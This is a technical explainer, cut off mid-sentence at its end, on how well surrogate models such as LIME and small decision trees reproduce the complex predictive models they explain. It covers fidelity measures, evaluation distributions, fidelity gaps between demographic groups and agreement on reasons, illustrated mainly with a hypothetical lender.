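# Consistency between a model and the surrogate that explains it

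## Predictive models, their surrogates and the people who rely on both

In explainable AI, a surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complicated one, so that people can read the simple model instead. Many banks, insurers and hospitals run models that nobody can follow by inspection, such as an ensemble of several hundred decision trees or a neural network with millions of weights. An analyst can still feed such a model inputs, record its outputs, and fit a short decision tree or a linear formula to the record. Colleagues then study the tree or formula to learn how the complicated model behaves.

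The *primary model*, written f, is the one whose outputs an organisation acts on. The *surrogate*, written g, is a second model fitted to imitate all or part of f. An *operator* is a person or organisation that runs f and acts on, checks or answers for its outputs. The two models can disagree from the day g is fitted. They can also start to disagree later, when f, its inputs or g changes, and the operator may not notice.

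### A lender with two models

A hypothetical consumer lender uses a primary model to estimate each applicant's probability of default from 60 facts, and declines anyone above 10%. The model combines several hundred trees, and no member of staff can trace a score through them. The staff who handle applications instead use a one-page chart showing a decision tree with three levels. The first question is whether debt payments exceed 40% of income, and the second is whether the applicant has missed a payment in the past two years. The third is about length of credit history on some branches and time in the current job on others. The three yes-or-no answers lead to one of eight boxes, called leaves, each marked "approve" or "decline".

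An analyst made this chart in three steps. She chose 20,000 past applications as inputs, ran f on each one and recorded the decision, then fitted the tree to predict those decisions. The lender's files also show which borrowers repaid, but she left that column out because the chart is meant to describe f, and f can be wrong about who repays. The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* describes the same procedure for an insurer that prices car policies, though it divides the steps differently. The insurer trains the opaque model, runs it on a new dataset, then fits a readable model to its predictions.

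For these three steps, the analyst only needs to query f, not look inside it. If the lender replaces its ensemble with a neural network, she can use the same method, but she has to repeat the steps because the old chart describes the ensemble.

The chart is a *global surrogate*, meant to imitate f over all the inputs f receives. A *local surrogate* is meant to imitate f only near one input, such as a single applicant.

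### Fidelity and accuracy

*Fidelity* is agreement between g and f on a stated set of inputs, while *accuracy* is agreement with the truth. Suppose the analyst held 5,000 applications out of the fitting, and the chart and the primary model give the same decision on 4,600 of them. The chart's fidelity on that set is 92%. She can measure fidelity on any set of applications, including those the lender refused, because f gives an output for every application. Accuracy is harder to measure because the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

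The distinction goes back to the 1990s, when several groups were trying to extract readable rules from neural networks. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN, an algorithm that fits a decision tree to a network's predictions. Ordinary tree-fitting runs short of data near the bottom of the tree, where each branch covers few examples. TREPAN therefore generates random examples that satisfy every condition on the branch so far and queries the network for their classes, until it has at least 1,000 examples from which to choose the next split. It first expands the node where growth should raise fidelity most, ranking each node by the share of inputs that reach it multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and network disagree. Craven and Shavlik capped their trees at 15 internal nodes and compared them on four tasks with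 other methods, including C4.5, a standard tree-fitting algorithm.

| Task | Network accuracy | Accuracy of C4.5 tree fitted to the data | Accuracy of TREPAN tree | Fidelity of TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

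The trees fitted to the network's answers were more accurate than the trees fitted to the data on all four tasks. In the promoter row, unlike the others, the tree was right more often than it agreed with the network. With two classes, exactly one of the models is right whenever they disagree, so the figures imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on between 5% and 6% of the sequences. Those cases make the tree a better classifier but a worse description of the network.

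A surrogate can have high fidelity to a model and still predict actual outcomes less accurately than the model does. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) fitted a linear surrogate to a small neural network that predicts medical insurance costs. The surrogate accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's outputs but only 67% of the variation in actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model fitted directly to the costs. This result comes from one dataset and one network, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere.

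### Local surrogates and LIME

A chart with eight leaves is too coarse for many questions about one applicant. The best-known method for such questions is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced for classifiers of any kind. It builds a new surrogate for each decision it explains:

1. Perturb the input. LIME makes many altered copies of the input x. For a text it deletes words at random, and for an image it greys out patches. For a loan application, software can change some of the values.
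2. Query f on every copy z and record the output f(z).
3. Weight every copy by its closeness to the original. The weight is $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where D is a measure of distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls away.
4. Fit a linear model g to the recorded outputs, using no more than K parts of the input, with K small enough for a person to take in. The fit makes the weighted squared error as small as it can:

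$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here z′ is the copy in the simplified form that g works with, for instance a list of which words are present.

Suppose f gives one applicant a 14% chance of default and the lender declines her. LIME might return three terms: a missed payment adds 5 percentage points, a high debt ratio adds 4, and eight years in the same job takes off 2. Each number is an *attribution*, a statement of how much one part of the input contributed to the output. These attributions describe f only near this applicant, so LIME could return different terms for someone with twice her income.

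The person running LIME decides how near counts as "near" by choosing the width σ. The ICO's *Annexe 3*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, warns that the right definition of the neighbourhood remains unclear and that small changes in its scale can produce very different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that f may curve so sharply around x that no linear model fits it even there. They suggest estimating the fit on the perturbed copies and showing the estimate to the user. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures local fidelity in much this way, on a batch of perturbed samples around the chosen case. These samples are artificial neighbours, few of which may resemble real loan applicants.

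Ribeiro and colleagues also say that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, but that global fidelity would imply local fidelity. The second claim is true if the surrogate matches f everywhere, but not if it only matches f on average. The lender's chart agrees with f on 92% of applicants and could still be wrong about nearly everyone who resembles the woman above.

Since 2023, researchers have also trained surrogates for the internal computation of large language models. These include sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which are networks that re-express a model's internal signals as features people can try to label. They are far bigger than a one-page chart, but they are also separate models fitted to the original.

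### What does not count as a surrogate

Some explanations are computed directly from f. For example, an analyst can compute the gradient of a neural network's output, which gives the rate at which the output changes as each input changes, and report the inputs with the steepest slopes. Such attributions can mislead, but they involve no surrogate g that could be inconsistent with f. SHAP, a popular method that averages how much the output changes when an input's real value replaces a stand-in, is a borderline case. It uses differences between f's own outputs, but *Methods Overview*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, describes both SHAP and LIME as "a kind of 'model'" on top of the one they explain, and doubts that either suits high-stakes justification.

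A model that is readable in itself is not a surrogate either, even if it looks exactly like one. Imagine that the lender had fitted its three-level tree to repayment records and then used the tree to approve and decline. The page on the wall could be identical, but the tree would now be the primary model, and a member of staff who followed its branches would be following the decision itself. (Some researchers hold that high-stakes decisions should always work like this.)

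Engineers use the word "surrogate" in another sense. Simulating the airflow over a wing may take hours, so designers fit a quick approximation to a limited number of simulation runs and use it to search for promising shapes. The approximation saves computing time, and nobody needs to be able to read it. In explainable AI, the model f is usually quick to run, and people build the surrogate so that they can read it.

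### What operators use a surrogate for

Operators read g mainly to override single decisions, find faults in f, give reasons to the people f affects, and answer to a regulator. In each case they want to know something about f, but nothing guarantees that g describes f accurately. The surrogate takes no part in the decision, so if the analyst had swapped two branches of the chart by mistake, every applicant would still get the same decision. The lender's ordinary business wouldn't expose the error either. When f underestimates a risk, loans go bad and the losses appear in the accounts, but a wrong chart causes no bad loans by itself, so somebody has to compare the two models on purpose. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for reasoning over decision trees, states that where the tree is a surrogate, high fidelity is something "we need to assume".

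The most immediate use of an explanation is to decide whether to override the model. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a doctor whose model predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor uses medical knowledge to accept or reject the prediction. At the lender, an underwriter might see that the chart attributes a refusal to a missed payment, learn that the bank had recorded the payment wrongly, and approve the loan. If f had in fact refused because of something the chart leaves out, she has accepted a risk she never examined. She may also not think to question the chart. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, cites evidence that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the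 explanation.

Surrogates have a better record at finding faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it scored 94% on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. Using global surrogates to look for faults is common in finance. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022), written partly by staff of the bank Capital One, reports that experts typically want to check whether a model's decisions make sense, where it errs within subgroups, and how it treats particular subgroups.

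Language models can now write the surrogates. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained models of stroke outcome on trial data and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, for example by reversing the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, audited each copy three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. Across these and the clean models, its surrogates reproduced on average 97.6% of the variation in the outputs. A script that the researchers wrote to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24. The language model also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 reports that a program could check failed the check. Most of the failures were real features of the model that fell below the check's threshold, but 15% of the checkable reports described something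 that was not in the model. The language model's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, which few clinicians are likely to read, while an analyst's somewhat less faithful version had 42. The ICO describes this trade-off as seemingly unavoidable, since a surrogate has to be simple enough to understand and complex enough to represent f.

A surrogate that is roughly right can still point an expert towards a fault, because the expert can test the suspicion on f. An applicant who receives a reason for refusal cannot run that test. In the United States, *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the lending rule, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The list can be short, since according to the commentary more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, but where a scoring system made the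 decision, the lender may not omit any factor that was a principal reason.

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who was refused a ten-euro-a-month phone contract after an automated credit assessment. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the court held that handing over the algorithm is not enough, and that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied". The first point favours a simple explanation such as a surrogate, but the second makes a surrogate hard to rely on, because it is a procedure the lender did not apply. In Colorado, banks must show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them from 1 January 2027, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). A lender that took its list from the surrogate would name three or four items out of 60.

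The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) noted that after-the-fact explanation methods "approximate models" and told lenders they must be able to validate the approximation, which might be impossible for the least readable models. The bureau withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, as the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records. But the circular was an interpretation, and the requirement to give accurate reasons comes from the lending rule and its commentary, so a lender that copies its reasons from a chart still needs some way of knowing that those reasons are accurate for f.

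## Measuring whether surrogate and model give the same outputs

An operator can check a surrogate by running it and the primary model on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. A surrogate that approves an applicant whom the primary model refused cannot explain the refusal. Matching outputs are only a minimum, though, because the two models can refuse the same applicant for different reasons.

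Researchers have not settled on a way to score how closely a surrogate's outputs match the model's. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics in 362 publications into 41 groups and found no standard protocol for evaluating explanations. DFKI, the German research centre behind that review, publishes an online catalogue of the metrics. Its entry on output agreement covers accuracy, squared error, correlation and KL divergence, and the same surrogate can score well on one of these and poorly on another.

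### Comparing decisions

When f and g both output a label, such as "approve" or "refuse", the simplest measure is the share of inputs on which the labels match:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=g(x_i)]$$

The term in the sum is 1 when the two labels match and 0 otherwise. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula for a three-level decision tree, the kind of surrogate the lender has on its wall.

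Suppose the lender fits a new chart and tests it on 10,000 applications, with these results:

| | Chart approves | Chart refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| f approves | 8,800 | 200 | 9,000 |
| f refuses | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The labels match on 9,500 applications, so agreement is 95%. That is only five percentage points better than a chart that approves every applicant, which would score 90% because f approves nine in ten.

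Cohen's kappa is a measure that allows for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that the two models would reach by chance if each handed out its labels at its usual rates:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here f approves 90% of applicants and the chart approves 91%. By chance, both would approve 81.9% of applicants and both would refuse 0.9%, so $p_e$ is 82.8%. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.828)/(1 − 0.828), or about 0.71. The one-word chart has a kappa of zero.

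Kappa can rank two comparisons in the opposite order from raw agreement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compared two automatic classifiers that judged whether language models' written reasoning was faithful. On one type of test case the classifiers agreed 82.3% of the time with a kappa of 0.35, and on another they agreed 80.8% of the time with a kappa of 0.42. Neither classifier was a surrogate for the other, but kappa is calculated the same way for a surrogate and its model. By the paper's convention, a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60 is "moderate", and the lender's 0.71 is above that range. This doesn't show that 0.71 is high enough for the lender, because the convention doesn't take into account what the lender uses the chart for.

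The lender must give reasons to the people it refuses, but of the 1,000 applicants whom f refused, the chart refuses only 700, or 70%. For the other 300, an employee who follows the branches arrives at "approve" and finds no reason to put in the refusal letter. DFKI's catalogue lists computing fidelity separately for each class as a remedy for such unbalanced data. Kappa is useful for summarizing agreement in a single number when one label dominates, but an operator who cares about one kind of decision should check fidelity for that kind separately.

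### Comparing scores and probabilities

Comparing only the decisions ignores the probabilities behind them. If the lender's cut-off is 10%, probabilities of 9.9% from f and 10.1% from g count as a mismatch even though they are nearly equal, while 11% and 90% count as a match.

For numerical outputs the usual measure is R-squared, the share of the variation in f's outputs that the surrogate reproduces:

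$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (f(x_i)-g(x_i))^2}{\sum_i (f(x_i)-\bar f)^2}$$

Here $\bar f$ is the average of f's outputs on the evaluation set. A score of 1 means that g matches f perfectly on that set, and a negative score means that g does worse than always predicting $\bar f$. *φ-Table* (2025) applies the formula to a linear surrogate of a whole model, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* applies it to perturbed copies of one input.

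R-squared suits outputs such as insurance costs, because it doesn't depend on the currency and can be compared across models. But it divides the squared error by the variance of f's outputs, so small errors can make it very low when those outputs vary little. Suppose f gives a group of safe applicants probabilities spread evenly between 1% and 2%, and the surrogate is always half a percentage point too high. R-squared is then about −2, although few lenders would care about the difference. Munoz and colleagues instead divide each error by the larger of the two outputs, which suits amounts where proportional errors matter. On their scale, 1% against 2% scores 0.5 and 40% against 41% scores 0.98.

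When the outputs are probabilities, an operator can average the squared difference, $(g(x)-f(x))^2$, without normalizing it. This suits cases where a gap of five percentage points matters equally wherever it occurs. Taking the square root converts the average back to something like percentage points.

Some researchers report two measures together. Liu and Yang, who used a language model to write surrogates for 32 clinical models, reported R-squared and the mean absolute difference in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1−p)). That difference was 0.126 for the language model's surrogates and 0.186 for a human analyst's. At a predicted risk of 10%, an error of 0.126 would move the prediction to about 11.2%. The language model's surrogate was more faithful than the analyst's on 28 of the 32 models by R-squared and on 29 by log-odds, so the choice of measure hardly mattered here. By both measures,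 neural networks were the hardest to imitate, although Liu and Yang had expected tree models to be.

KL divergence gives more weight to errors on rare outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,g) = f\log\frac{f}{g} + (1-f)\log\frac{1-f}{1-g}$$

averaged over the inputs. If f gives a borrower a 2% chance of default and g gives 0.1%, the squared difference is 0.00036, exactly as it would be for 50% against 48.1%. But the KL divergence is 0.041 for the rare default and 0.0007 for the even chance, so it treats the first error as more than fifty times as large. An insurer that prices rare losses might want this.

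KL divergence becomes infinite if g gives zero probability to a class that has nonzero probability under f. A decision tree can easily do this, since every training example in a leaf may have the same label. *ExplainReduce* (2025), which describes a way of building a global explanation from many local ones, instead uses the squared Hellinger distance, which is half the sum of $(\sqrt{f_c}-\sqrt{g_c})^2$ over the classes c and never exceeds 1. The paper also calls the average loss "fidelity", so lower fidelity is better, and anyone comparing published figures has to check whether higher or lower values are better.

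### Choosing the evaluation distribution

All these measures are averages over inputs, so none of them has a value until somebody names the inputs and their relative weights. In the lender's test, the chart agrees with f on 70% of the applicants f refuses and on 97.8% of those it approves. Suppose those two rates stay fixed and only the mix of applicants changes:

| Share of applicants f refuses | Agreement | Kappa |
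|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.5% | 0.35 |
| 10% | 95.0% | 0.71 |
| 50% | 83.9% | 0.68 |
| 100% | 70.0% | 0 |

Neither model changes between these rows. If the lender started advertising to safer customers, agreement would rise and kappa would fall by half. Kappa corrects for unbalanced labels within a given set of applicants, but its value still depends on which set the analyst chose.

A surrogate that equals f on every possible input needs no evaluation distribution, because there are no disagreements to weight. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, contrasts this equivalence with fidelity on a finite set of points and describes "born-again trees", an algorithm that finds the smallest single decision tree equivalent to an ensemble. However, the search is computationally hard, and even the smallest equivalent tree may be far too large to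 read.

For an ordinary surrogate, the right distribution of test inputs depends on its use. A lender writing refusal letters should test the chart on refused applicants, and one looking for faults in f may also want to test it on unusual applicants. DFKI's catalogue also includes a test that alters each input slightly and measures how much the agreement changes. A surrogate that agrees with f on the original records but not on slightly altered ones has probably matched f only superficially.

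Test inputs are harder to choose for a local surrogate, because there are rarely enough real records close to one applicant and software has to generate them. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) scores local explanations by the root mean squared difference between the surrogate's and the model's outputs on 50,000 synthetic samples within a given radius of the input. The researcher chooses the radius, as with LIME's width σ.

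The way software represents the inputs also affects the fit. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME's median local R-squared rose to 0.620 with its option to sort numbers into bins, which turns an exact age into an age band. But the surrogate was then fitted to bands, so it does not show an applicant what difference one more year would make within the same band.

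### Agreement near the explained input

An average over a neighbourhood can also hide poor agreement at its centre, where the explained input is. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, used the mean squared difference of probabilities to measure how large this effect can be.

Burger first connects that measure to the Brier score, a standard penalty for probability forecasts. A forecaster who gives probability p to an event pays $(p-y)^2$, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose events really did happen with the probabilities that f gives. The expected penalty for forecasting g would be $f(1-g)^2 + (1-f)g^2$, which simplifies to $g^2 - 2fg + f$. The expected penalty for forecasting f itself would be $f - f^2$. Subtracting one from the other leaves

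$$g^2 - 2fg + f^2 = (g-f)^2$$

The squared difference is the extra penalty, or regret, from using the surrogate's probability in place of the model's. If the model f gives an applicant a 14% chance of default and the surrogate g gives 20%, the regret is 0.0036. The calculation treats f as the reference, whether or not f is right about who defaults.

Burger trained a small neural network on 2,000 synthetic points forming two interlocking crescents, then picked 50 places where the network was almost undecided, with a probability between 49% and 51%. Around each place, Burger scattered 3,000 random points, fitted a logistic regression (a simple model that outputs a probability) to the network's decisions there, and compared the two models on 4,500 new points.

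| Distance from the explained input | Share of test points | Mean squared difference | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.795 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.742 |

Taking square roots, the typical disagreement was about 33 percentage points near the explained input and 23 over the whole neighbourhood. The overall figure is an average of the regional figures, weighted by how many test points fall in each region. If μ is the evaluation distribution and $A_1,\dots,A_K$ are regions that divide up the neighbourhood, then

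$$D_\mu(g,f) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\mu(A_k)\,D_{\mu(\cdot\mid A_k)}(g,f)$$

where D is the mean squared difference. The region nearest the explained input held only 4.3% of the weight, so its large errors barely affected the total. With more input variables the imbalance tends to get worse, because most points drawn from a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions land far from its centre.

The last column of the table compares the surrogate with a reference predictor r that is meant to be easy to beat:

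$$\mathrm{TMS}_\mu(g;r) = 1 - \frac{D_\mu(g,f)}{D_\mu(r,f)}$$

A score of 1 means exact agreement with f, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative score means the surrogate is worse than the reference. Burger's reference was a constant, the network's average output on the points used for fitting. If it were the average over the evaluation points, the formula would be the same as R-squared. Unlike R-squared, Burger's version lets an operator choose whatever reference is relevant. For the lender's chart, the obvious reference is "always approve", which disagrees with f on 10% of applicants. The chart disagrees on 5%, so its skill is 0.5, which is a more realistic description than 95% agreement.

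Burger's experiment is a hard case for a local surrogate because the explained inputs all lie on the network's decision boundary and the random points spread widely around them. The surrogate and network may disagree less on typical inputs. But people close to a lender's cut-off may well be the most likely to ask for an explanation. Fitting the surrogate to the network's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions made almost no difference, with a disagreement of 0.1093 near the explained input.

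### Test inputs that could not exist

Another problem with synthetic test inputs is that some describe impossible people. Burger took five numerical features from a dataset of US census records (age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours) and generated 5,000 variations on each of 250 real people by adding Gaussian noise. About 72.9% of the variations broke a physical constraint, usually by having a negative capital gain or loss, which the dataset records as amounts that cannot fall below zero. This is so common because, when both amounts are zero, the noise makes each negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three cases out of four.

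Noise that preserved the correlations between the variables did not help, and the rate was 73.2%. In a breast cancer dataset, such noise did cut the share of unusual points from 66.4% to 11.7% for two almost perfectly correlated measurements. But a record can match the usual correlations and still contain a negative amount. When Burger drew test records from the 150 most similar real people instead, none broke a constraint.

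These rates depend heavily on the variables. When Burger ran LIME's own generator on six census variables, of which only age and working hours were numerical, just 0.2% of the samples broke a physical constraint. An operator therefore can't assume that most of LIME's samples are impossible. Many were still odd, however. A detector flagged 35.9% of them as anomalous, compared with 10.1% of real held-out records.

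Burger also tested surrogates fitted to the two kinds of sample on the 50 real records nearest each person. The mean squared difference was 0.0172 with LIME's samples and 0.0064 with samples drawn from similar real people. The two methods differed in several ways, including how far the samples spread, so the result doesn't show that realism alone made the difference. LIME's linear surrogates also returned a number below 0 or above 1 for 18% of the real records. KL divergence has no meaning for such outputs, whereas the squared difference can still be computed. (Shuffling the samples changed the attributions much more than it changed the agreement, which is a different kind of failure.)

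### A faithful surrogate can miss what makes the model good

High fidelity on a sensible evaluation distribution still leaves open how well the surrogate predicts the world. Eshbaugh studies this with a *linearity score*, which is the R-squared between a network and the best linear imitation of it:

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

A score near 1 means that a linear formula reproduces the network almost completely. As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on the curve $x\sin x$ between −4 and 4. The network captured 98% of the variation, but the score was −0.01. A score near zero is correct here because the curve is symmetrical about zero, so the best straight line through it is flat.

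In the medical insurance example from the previous section, the linearity score was 0.92, yet the surrogate predicted actual costs less well than a linear model fitted directly to them. The network explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in costs than that direct linear model did. The 8% of the network's behaviour that the surrogate left out was therefore large enough to contain most of the network's advantage in predicting costs.

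That does not fully explain why the surrogate did worse than the direct linear model. If the network had learned the exact average cost for each kind of patient, the best linear fit to the network and the best linear fit to the costs would be the same formula. The two formulas differed, so the surrogate had probably copied some of the network's mistakes.

Eshbaugh's second real dataset covers California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the models only on districts in the middle 80% of the income range, then tested them on the poorest and richest tenths as well. Errors here are root-mean-square errors on actual prices.

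| Districts | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error minus network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | about 0.65 | 0.519 | +0.199 |
| Poorest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | +0.128 |
| Richest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | −0.086 |

The surrogate imitated the network as well in the richest districts as in the middle ones, but in the richest it predicted prices better than the network did. The network became much less accurate outside its training range, and the surrogate's linear formula happened to extrapolate better.

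A surrogate should reproduce the network's errors if the aim is to describe the network. Someone who asks why the network overvalued a house needs a description that includes the overvaluation, and a surrogate that corrected the error would hide it. People who use the surrogate for other purposes, such as learning what drives house prices or replacing the network to save money, need it to be accurate about actual prices, and they have to measure that separately.

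In the poorest districts, however, the surrogate failed at description too. Eshbaugh attributes the score of 0.289 to the network's strongly non-linear behaviour there. A smaller denominator may also have contributed, if the network's valuations vary less among poor districts. In either case, an operator who had measured fidelity only in the middle of the income range would have had no warning of this failure.

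### Gaps between demographic groups

Poor districts are one example of a group for which an average can mislead. With 95% agreement overall, a group that makes up a tenth of applicants could have agreement as low as 50%, if all the disagreements fell within it. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how unequal fidelity is in practice. They used two quantities. One is the largest shortfall of any group from the average,

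$$\Delta = \max_j\,\bigl[\text{fidelity(everyone)} - \text{fidelity(group } j)\bigr]$$

and the other is the average difference in fidelity between pairs of groups.

Researchers trained neural networks and logistic regressions to predict income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They explained each model with two local methods (LIME and SHAP) and two global surrogates, a sparse decision tree and a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input. The largest gaps in fidelity, or agreement with the model, appeared for the neural network that predicted bar results. Fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 percentage points below average with LIME, 13.5 with the additive model and 11.5 with the tree. Overall fidelity for the local methods exceeded 85% throughout. The gaps were far smaller on the intensive care and reoffending data,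 at 1.2 points or less. SHAP had no gaps when it used every input, because its attributions then add up to the model's output by construction, but gaps appeared when the researchers kept only some of the inputs.

The group with the lowest fidelity was sometimes a majority. On the income data, LIME's fidelity to the neural network was 20.6 points lower for one sex than for the other, but only 6.9 points below the average. These figures imply that the sex with lower fidelity made up about two-thirds of the records, which in this dataset means men.

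The choice of measure also affects the gaps between groups. When a tree was the surrogate for the logistic regression that predicts intensive care deaths, agreement on labels differed by 1.2 points between the sexes, while AUROC differed by 8.1 points. AUROC measures how reliably the surrogate ranks patients whom the regression labels as likely to die above the others. The classes are unequal in these data, so a surrogate can match most labels and still rank patients badly.

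Even when a surrogate agrees with the model about equally often for two groups, it can reverse which group the model appears to favor. Suppose the lender's 10,000 applicants are half women and half men, and f refuses 700 women and 300 men. The chart wrongly approves 300 people, all women, and wrongly refuses 200, all men. Agreement is then 94% for women and 96% for men, but f approves 86% of women and 94% of men, while the chart approves 92% of women and 90% of men. Anyone who used the chart to check for discrimination would wrongly conclude that f approves women slightly more often than men.

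Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the surrogate's gap in approval rates minus the model's gap equals the difference between the groups' average errors, where errors in opposite directions cancel. In the lender's case, the average error is +6 points for women and −4 for men, so the apparent gap shifts by 10 points. An operator using a surrogate to audit f for fairness should therefore check the direction of the errors in each group as well as their number.

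Balagopalan and colleagues refitted LIME's surrogates with extra weight on the examples that a first fit got wrong, which narrowed the fidelity gaps between groups for neural networks on three of the four datasets. Fitting the tree surrogates to data with equal numbers from each group mostly didn't help, and in one case it widened the gap substantially. In a simulation of law school admissions, larger fidelity gaps led to more unequal decisions, but its assumptions about how people respond to explanations came from a study of a different task.

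Later work has looked for causes of these gaps between groups. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) applied LIME to models of synthetic data and varied one condition at a time. Unequal sample sizes had little effect, producing gaps of at most 1.6 percentage points. Training data that covered only part of one group's range produced gaps of up to 4.5 points. The largest gap, 27.6 points, occurred when the relationship between inputs and outcome differed strongly between the groups and the neural network did not have group membership as an input. When it did, the gap was 5.9 points. Results on real income data did not fully match this pattern. For instance, better coverage of one group's range narrowed the gap for some models and widened it for others.

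*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, argues that local linear fits are less faithful for minority groups whose features lie in sparse or sharply curved regions of the data. Disparities between groups also seem more likely when the explained model is complex and non-linear. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) found this in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, although they scored the attributions, not the outputs. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, also scored attributions, for five language models and six explanation methods. They found that gender gaps persisted even when the models were trained only on unbiased data, so cleaning the training data may not be enough to remove them.

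The gaps seem to shrink when explanations are very faithful overall. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examined explanations that language models write in prose and found 19 disparities in faithfulness between social groups, none of them in the two most faithful models. The smaller models made mistakes on particular input values that were more common in some groups than in others. Withholding protected attributes such as sex made this worse. The values in explanations for women were 95.6% accurate when the models could see those attributes and 84.2% accurate when they could not.

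## When the outputs agree and the reasons do not

Suppose the lender holds two debt figures for every applicant, one from the credit bureau and one from the application form. Its software fills in the form from the bureau's report, so the two figures are equal in every past record. To keep the example small, suppose also that f refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income according to the bureau, while the chart refuses anyone above 40% according to the form. With 1 standing for "refuse",

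$$f(x)=\mathbf{1}[x_{\text{bureau}}>0.4],\qquad g(x)=\mathbf{1}[x_{\text{form}}>0.4]$$

The two models agree on every past application, so agreement is 100% and kappa is 1, overall and in every demographic group, and reweighting the records would not change either value. The lender then starts letting applicants enter the figure themselves. One applicant enters 35% where the bureau reports 45%. The primary model rejects her application, but an employee who follows the chart approves it.

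Running both models on existing records shows only that their outputs agree. To find out whether they respond to the same inputs, an analyst has to intervene by changing one input, holding the rest fixed and seeing how each output changes. If she takes a refused applicant with 45% in both debt fields and lowers only the bureau's figure to 35%, f switches to "approve" and the chart does not. This single query is enough to tell the models apart, but it uses a record with two different debt figures, which no applicant had ever produced. Any test that distinguishes these two models has to use a record that differs from the existing data in this way.

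In this example the wrong reason does limited harm, because "your debt payments are too high" describes both models. The harm is greater when the matching inputs mean different things. If everyone from one district had a short credit history, f could reject applicants by district while the chart rejected them by length of credit history, and an auditor reading the chart would not learn that f used the district.

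### Tests of agreement on reasons

DFKI calls agreement on reasons "internal fidelity". To measure it, an analyst runs the same attribution method on the model and its surrogate for the same inputs and compares the results. Few researchers seem to do this. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications and list only three for this measure.

The simplest comparison is the overlap of the top-ranked features. If $T_k(f,x)$ is the set of k inputs with the largest attributions for f at x, then

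$$\text{overlap}_k(x)=\frac{|T_k(f,x)\cap T_k(g,x)|}{k}$$

*Can we Agree?* (2023) applies this measure to inputs ranked by absolute SHAP value and averages it over pairs of models. Because the ranking ignores signs, the overlap can be perfect even if long employment counts in an applicant's favour in f and against her in g. The measure also ignores the order within the top k. With d inputs, the average overlap expected by chance is k/d. This is 5% for three inputs out of 60 but 50% for three out of six, so a published overlap means little without the number of inputs.

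The other common test compares how the outputs change when the analyst removes parts of the input. For each part i, she records the change in each model's output,

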